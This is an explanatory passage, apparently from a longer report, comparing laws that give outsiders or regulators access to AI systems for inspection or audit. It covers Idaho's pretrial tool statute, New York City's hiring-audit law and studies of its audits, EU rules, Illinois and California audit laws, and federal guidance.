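Public-records laws let outsiders request one set of documents at a time. A few newer laws put a standing duty on whoever builds or uses an AI system to open it to inspection or have it audited. Idaho and New York City have had such laws long enough to provide some evidence of how they work. The newest, in Illinois and California, take effect in stages until 2029.

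### Idaho's open pretrial tools

Idaho's 2019 statute comes closest to treating software as a court record. It covers pretrial risk assessment tools, which help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* describes it as the first U.S. law to set requirements for public access to the design and data behind such tools. The Idaho House passed the bill unanimously.

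The text, which FindLaw reproduces, requires everything the builder used to build or validate a tool to be open to "public inspection, auditing, and testing." The same applies to later records of how officials use the tool and whether it works. Anyone can exercise this right, so an auditor needs no accreditation. Defendants can also review the calculations and data behind their own scores.

The ban on trade-secret claims is narrower. It only stops builders and users from asserting trade secrets "to quash discovery" in a criminal or civil case, so it protects people already in a lawsuit. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) describes the law more broadly, as preventing a trade-secrecy defense. If a newspaper asked for the same material without suing, a vendor could argue that the usual trade-secret exemption still applied. A court might well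 reject that argument, since the statute requires all the material to be open.

Legislators also dropped a requirement that would have given auditors more records. The original bill (LegiScan, *Idaho 2019 H0118 Introduced*, 2019) would have made public bodies validate a tool as free of bias before using it and post the report online. The enacted law opens any existing validation records but doesn't require anyone to create them.

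More than seven years after Idaho's law took effect, no outside audit relying on it appears to have been published. Idaho still uses tools that outsiders could test. Bannock County announced that it would start using the Public Safety Assessment in 2023, and an official there was documenting the first 18 months of data to validate it. Ada County was using a different tool. The confidentiality promise that once came with the Public Safety Assessment would conflict with Idaho's law.

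The law may have had effects despite the lack of audits. Vendors may disclose more because they know they can't refuse a defendant, and lawyers may have used the law in cases that left no published ruling. But the law grants a right of inspection without funding auditors, and Idaho is a small state with few newsrooms or universities that could do audits.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires an audit whether or not an outsider asks for one. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers city agencies as well as private employers, but only when they hire or promote people, so it doesn't apply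 to software that decides who gets public benefits.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, as in the Barcelona audit. Local Law 144 requires employers only to report the ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

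For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, as job seekers might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight can therefore decide it has nothing to publish, even if another employer using the same software has to post an audit.

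Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." A missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law, and outsiders can't tell which. A public body could avoid an audit duty in the same way by describing a risk score as one factor among many.

Employers also have reason not to publish their audits, because a published audit might give someone the evidence to bring a discrimination lawsuit. A lawsuit could cost much more than the fines, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day and which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some employers avoided the tools. That might protect applicants from a biased program, but it would not help them if the people who replaced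 it were just as biased.

### What the published audits contained

A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), suggests that many audits provided little information about how employers actually hired. The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from the law's first 16 months. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

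About three-quarters of the reports used records from real applicants. But the law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer could post an audit that covers few or none of its own decisions. Another 16 percent of the reports used test data. In one of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores would not measure how the tool treated real people.

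Missing information about applicants was a more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that everyone missing belonged to one group. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and *x* applicants had unknown details, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

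s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose the example above also included 25 applicants whose sex was unknown. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 125, or 32 percent. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 65 / 125, or 52 percent. With the men's rate held at 50 percent, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04, although the audit would report 0.8.

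Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the method's assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing details had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent. An auditor could narrow the range by collecting those details, but applicants may not want to give them.

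Even without this adjustment, 53 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96 percent of the individual ratios in an earlier, smaller set of audits were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count toward the 53 percent. A summary that gave only the share of ratios above 0.8 would not show how many audits had at least one below it.

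The law did produce evidence that outsiders could criticize. Gerchick and colleagues combined the audit results in a public dataset, which they could not have done if employers had sent their audits confidentially to the city. They recommend that future laws require a central public collection, a standard machine-readable format, and permanent copies of old audits. Courts similarly list filings on a docket and keep the earlier ones when a party files a correction.

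### How the city enforced its law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. New York's State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. In the December 2025 review, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

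In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt describe how the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's information line. Most of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Given these results, the very small number of complaints the department had received is poor evidence that employers were complying.

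The department had also checked 32 companies and found little wrong. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. Outside researchers had found these companies through their published audits, so neither check could show how many employers should have published an audit and didn't.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer checks of published audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced about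 a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. But according to Timko and Schmidt's summary, the Comptroller concluded that the department could act without a complaint and rarely did. A future audit law should explicitly grant the power to act without a complaint, because applicants and benefit claimants can't complain about a program they don't know exists.

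### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has a more complete system of vetted access, but it covers online platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers study data held by platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern either risks to society as a whole, such as threats to elections or children's safety, or the platform's measures against them.

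A researcher applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. The applicant must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and be able to keep the data secure. The regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision, and for many of the largest platforms that country is Ireland. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. Researchers must publish their results free of charge.

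The platform can object within 15 days, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. This avoids two weaknesses of American records law, which lets the holder of the data make the first decision on secrecy and leaves the researcher to sue to challenge it.

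Applications for confidential data opened on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. An older, simpler rule in Article 40 requires platforms to let qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, use data that is already public. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this too difficult. In December it fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for two other violations, which concerned its paid checkmarks and its advertising archive.

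X's fine shows that a regulator will penalize a refusal to give access, a penalty that is rare under records laws. But the fine did not concern confidential data and came only about five weeks after applications for such data opened, so it is weak evidence about whether vetted researchers will get the platforms' internal records. A housing agency could use the same procedure for its claim records, but Article 40 gives researchers no right to anything a government agency holds.

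### Access for authorities under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers government systems, including many that decide who qualifies for public benefits. It classes these benefits systems as high-risk and gives public authorities, not independent auditors, access to them.

Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, national regulators called market surveillance authorities can see a high-risk system's documentation and the data its provider used to train and test it. They can get the source code only if other testing methods have failed or proved insufficient and they need the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

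Article 77, as adopted in 2024, gives a narrower power to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions. They can obtain the documentation the Act requires when they need it for their work. If the documentation isn't enough to tell whether someone's rights were violated, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organize a technical test. Article 78 requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets and source code and to request only the data they strictly need.

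A newspaper or tenants' group that suspected a fault in the housing program could complain to the market surveillance authority, but it couldn't examine the program or make the authority share its findings. Its access would still depend on national records laws, like the one Civio used in Spain. Outsiders should find it easier to learn that a system exists, because the Act as adopted requires public authorities to register most of the high-risk systems they use in an EU database. Each entry must include a summary of the authority's assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. The Dutch register left out those findings for Avola, the welfare program. Entries in the EU database for police and migration systems will not be public.

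These powers have produced little so far because the duties they depend on have not begun. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the original Act, systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030. A benefits program may therefore not yet have to write the documentation a regulator would request.

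### Illinois requires audits of frontier developers

California and New York were the first American states to impose safety and reporting duties on companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require independent audits of them. The Illinois law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It concerns catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

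From January 2028, each of these developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and hire an auditor every year to check that it complies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The New Jersey DNA case, in which a vendor offered an inspection limited to handwritten notes, suggests that auditors may have trouble doing thorough technical work if developers use these powers fully.

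The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. Research on other kinds of audit associates this arrangement with lenient findings.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. State officials receive the redacted copy too, so they can't routinely check whether the redactions were necessary. A judge deciding a sealing motion, by contrast, reads the whole document. If state officials obtain the full report, the law exempts it from public-records requests.

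Penalties are much higher than in New York City, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits will check whether companies follow their own standards. A developer with a weak plan could therefore pass.

The law defines developers as nongovernmental and does not cover an agency that merely uses a model. If the housing agency scored claims with a product built on a frontier model, the Illinois audit would cover the developer's plan for catastrophic risks, but nobody would have to check whether the product wrongly flagged single parents.

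### California's auditors without required audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations." These would be auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The companies they assess may pay them at market rates, but the payment terms may not depend on the result.

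The law explicitly makes using one voluntary. An earlier version offered developers an incentive, according to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025). In lawsuits over harm caused by AI, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. Under the final version, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. This makes it harder for a company to avoid liability by getting a lenient audit, but it also gives companies less reason to pay for an audit.

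The final text of AB 1405, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who had a relevant job with the audited organization in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors can't negotiate a job there during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards. Each report must state what the auditor could not examine, including any important gaps in access. The report goes to the audited organization, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so it may not expose an agency that withheld records.

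The registration rule could also affect people who investigate government systems. A newspaper that calculated error rates from public records probably wouldn't be conducting a covered audit, but a university laboratory might be if a tenants' group hired it to check whether an agency's controls met state law. Registering mainly involves paying a fee and describing the auditor's methods, so the burden may be small, but an agency could cite a missing registration to dismiss the findings.

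Business groups objected that California was regulating auditors before the field had agreed on standards. The poor quality of many New York City audits partly supports this objection, but it is also a reason to set standards before requiring more audits. Cost is a more practical concern. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

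OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California bills and the Illinois law, but they prefer a national standard, according to MLex (2026). A bill introduced in Congress in July would require audits of frontier developers and override state laws that impose similar new duties on them. It had not advanced by September. Its wording concerns the risks of frontier models, so it probably wouldn't affect a law like Idaho's.

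### Rules for governments' own systems

The US federal government regulates its own AI mainly through instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to meet minimum standards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor their performance and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal.

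The memorandum also calls for an independent review, but the reviewer can be someone within the agency who did not help develop the system, so the review is not a third-party audit. Agencies can waive the standards in some cases, though they must report the waivers and publish a summary. They must also publish an annual list of how they use AI, with exceptions such as national security. An outsider who finds a system on the list still has to file a FOIA request to get the test results. The memorandum does not cover state and local agencies, which run many of the benefits programs that people have challenged in court.

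Some states and cities also keep lists of their automated systems. California law requires an inventory of the high-risk ones that state agencies use or plan to use. New York City publishes an annual report on its agencies' algorithmic tools, and the March 2026 edition listed a record number. But the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), which covers another Comptroller's audit. An agency that doesn't think of its formula as AI may never report it, much as an employer can decide that its hiring tool falls outside Local Law 144.

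| Law or rule | Who can examine the system | Does it reach a public body's system in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho's 2019 statute | Anyone | Yes, for pretrial risk tools |
| New York City Local Law 144 | An auditor the employer hires | Only for hiring and promotion |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | No, only large platforms and search engines |
| EU AI Act, Articles 74 and 77 | Regulators and rights bodies | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply |
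| Illinois's 2026 law | An auditor the developer hires | No, only large frontier developers |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody gains a right of access | No audit is required |
| Federal memorandum M-25-21 | The agency's own reviewers | Yes, for federal agencies |

If an American state agency ran the housing program, none of these laws would let an outside auditor examine it. Even Idaho's right of inspection would not apply there, because the program does not assess defendants. The auditor would have to rely on the state's public-records law, or wait for someone to sue and put the program's records in a court file.
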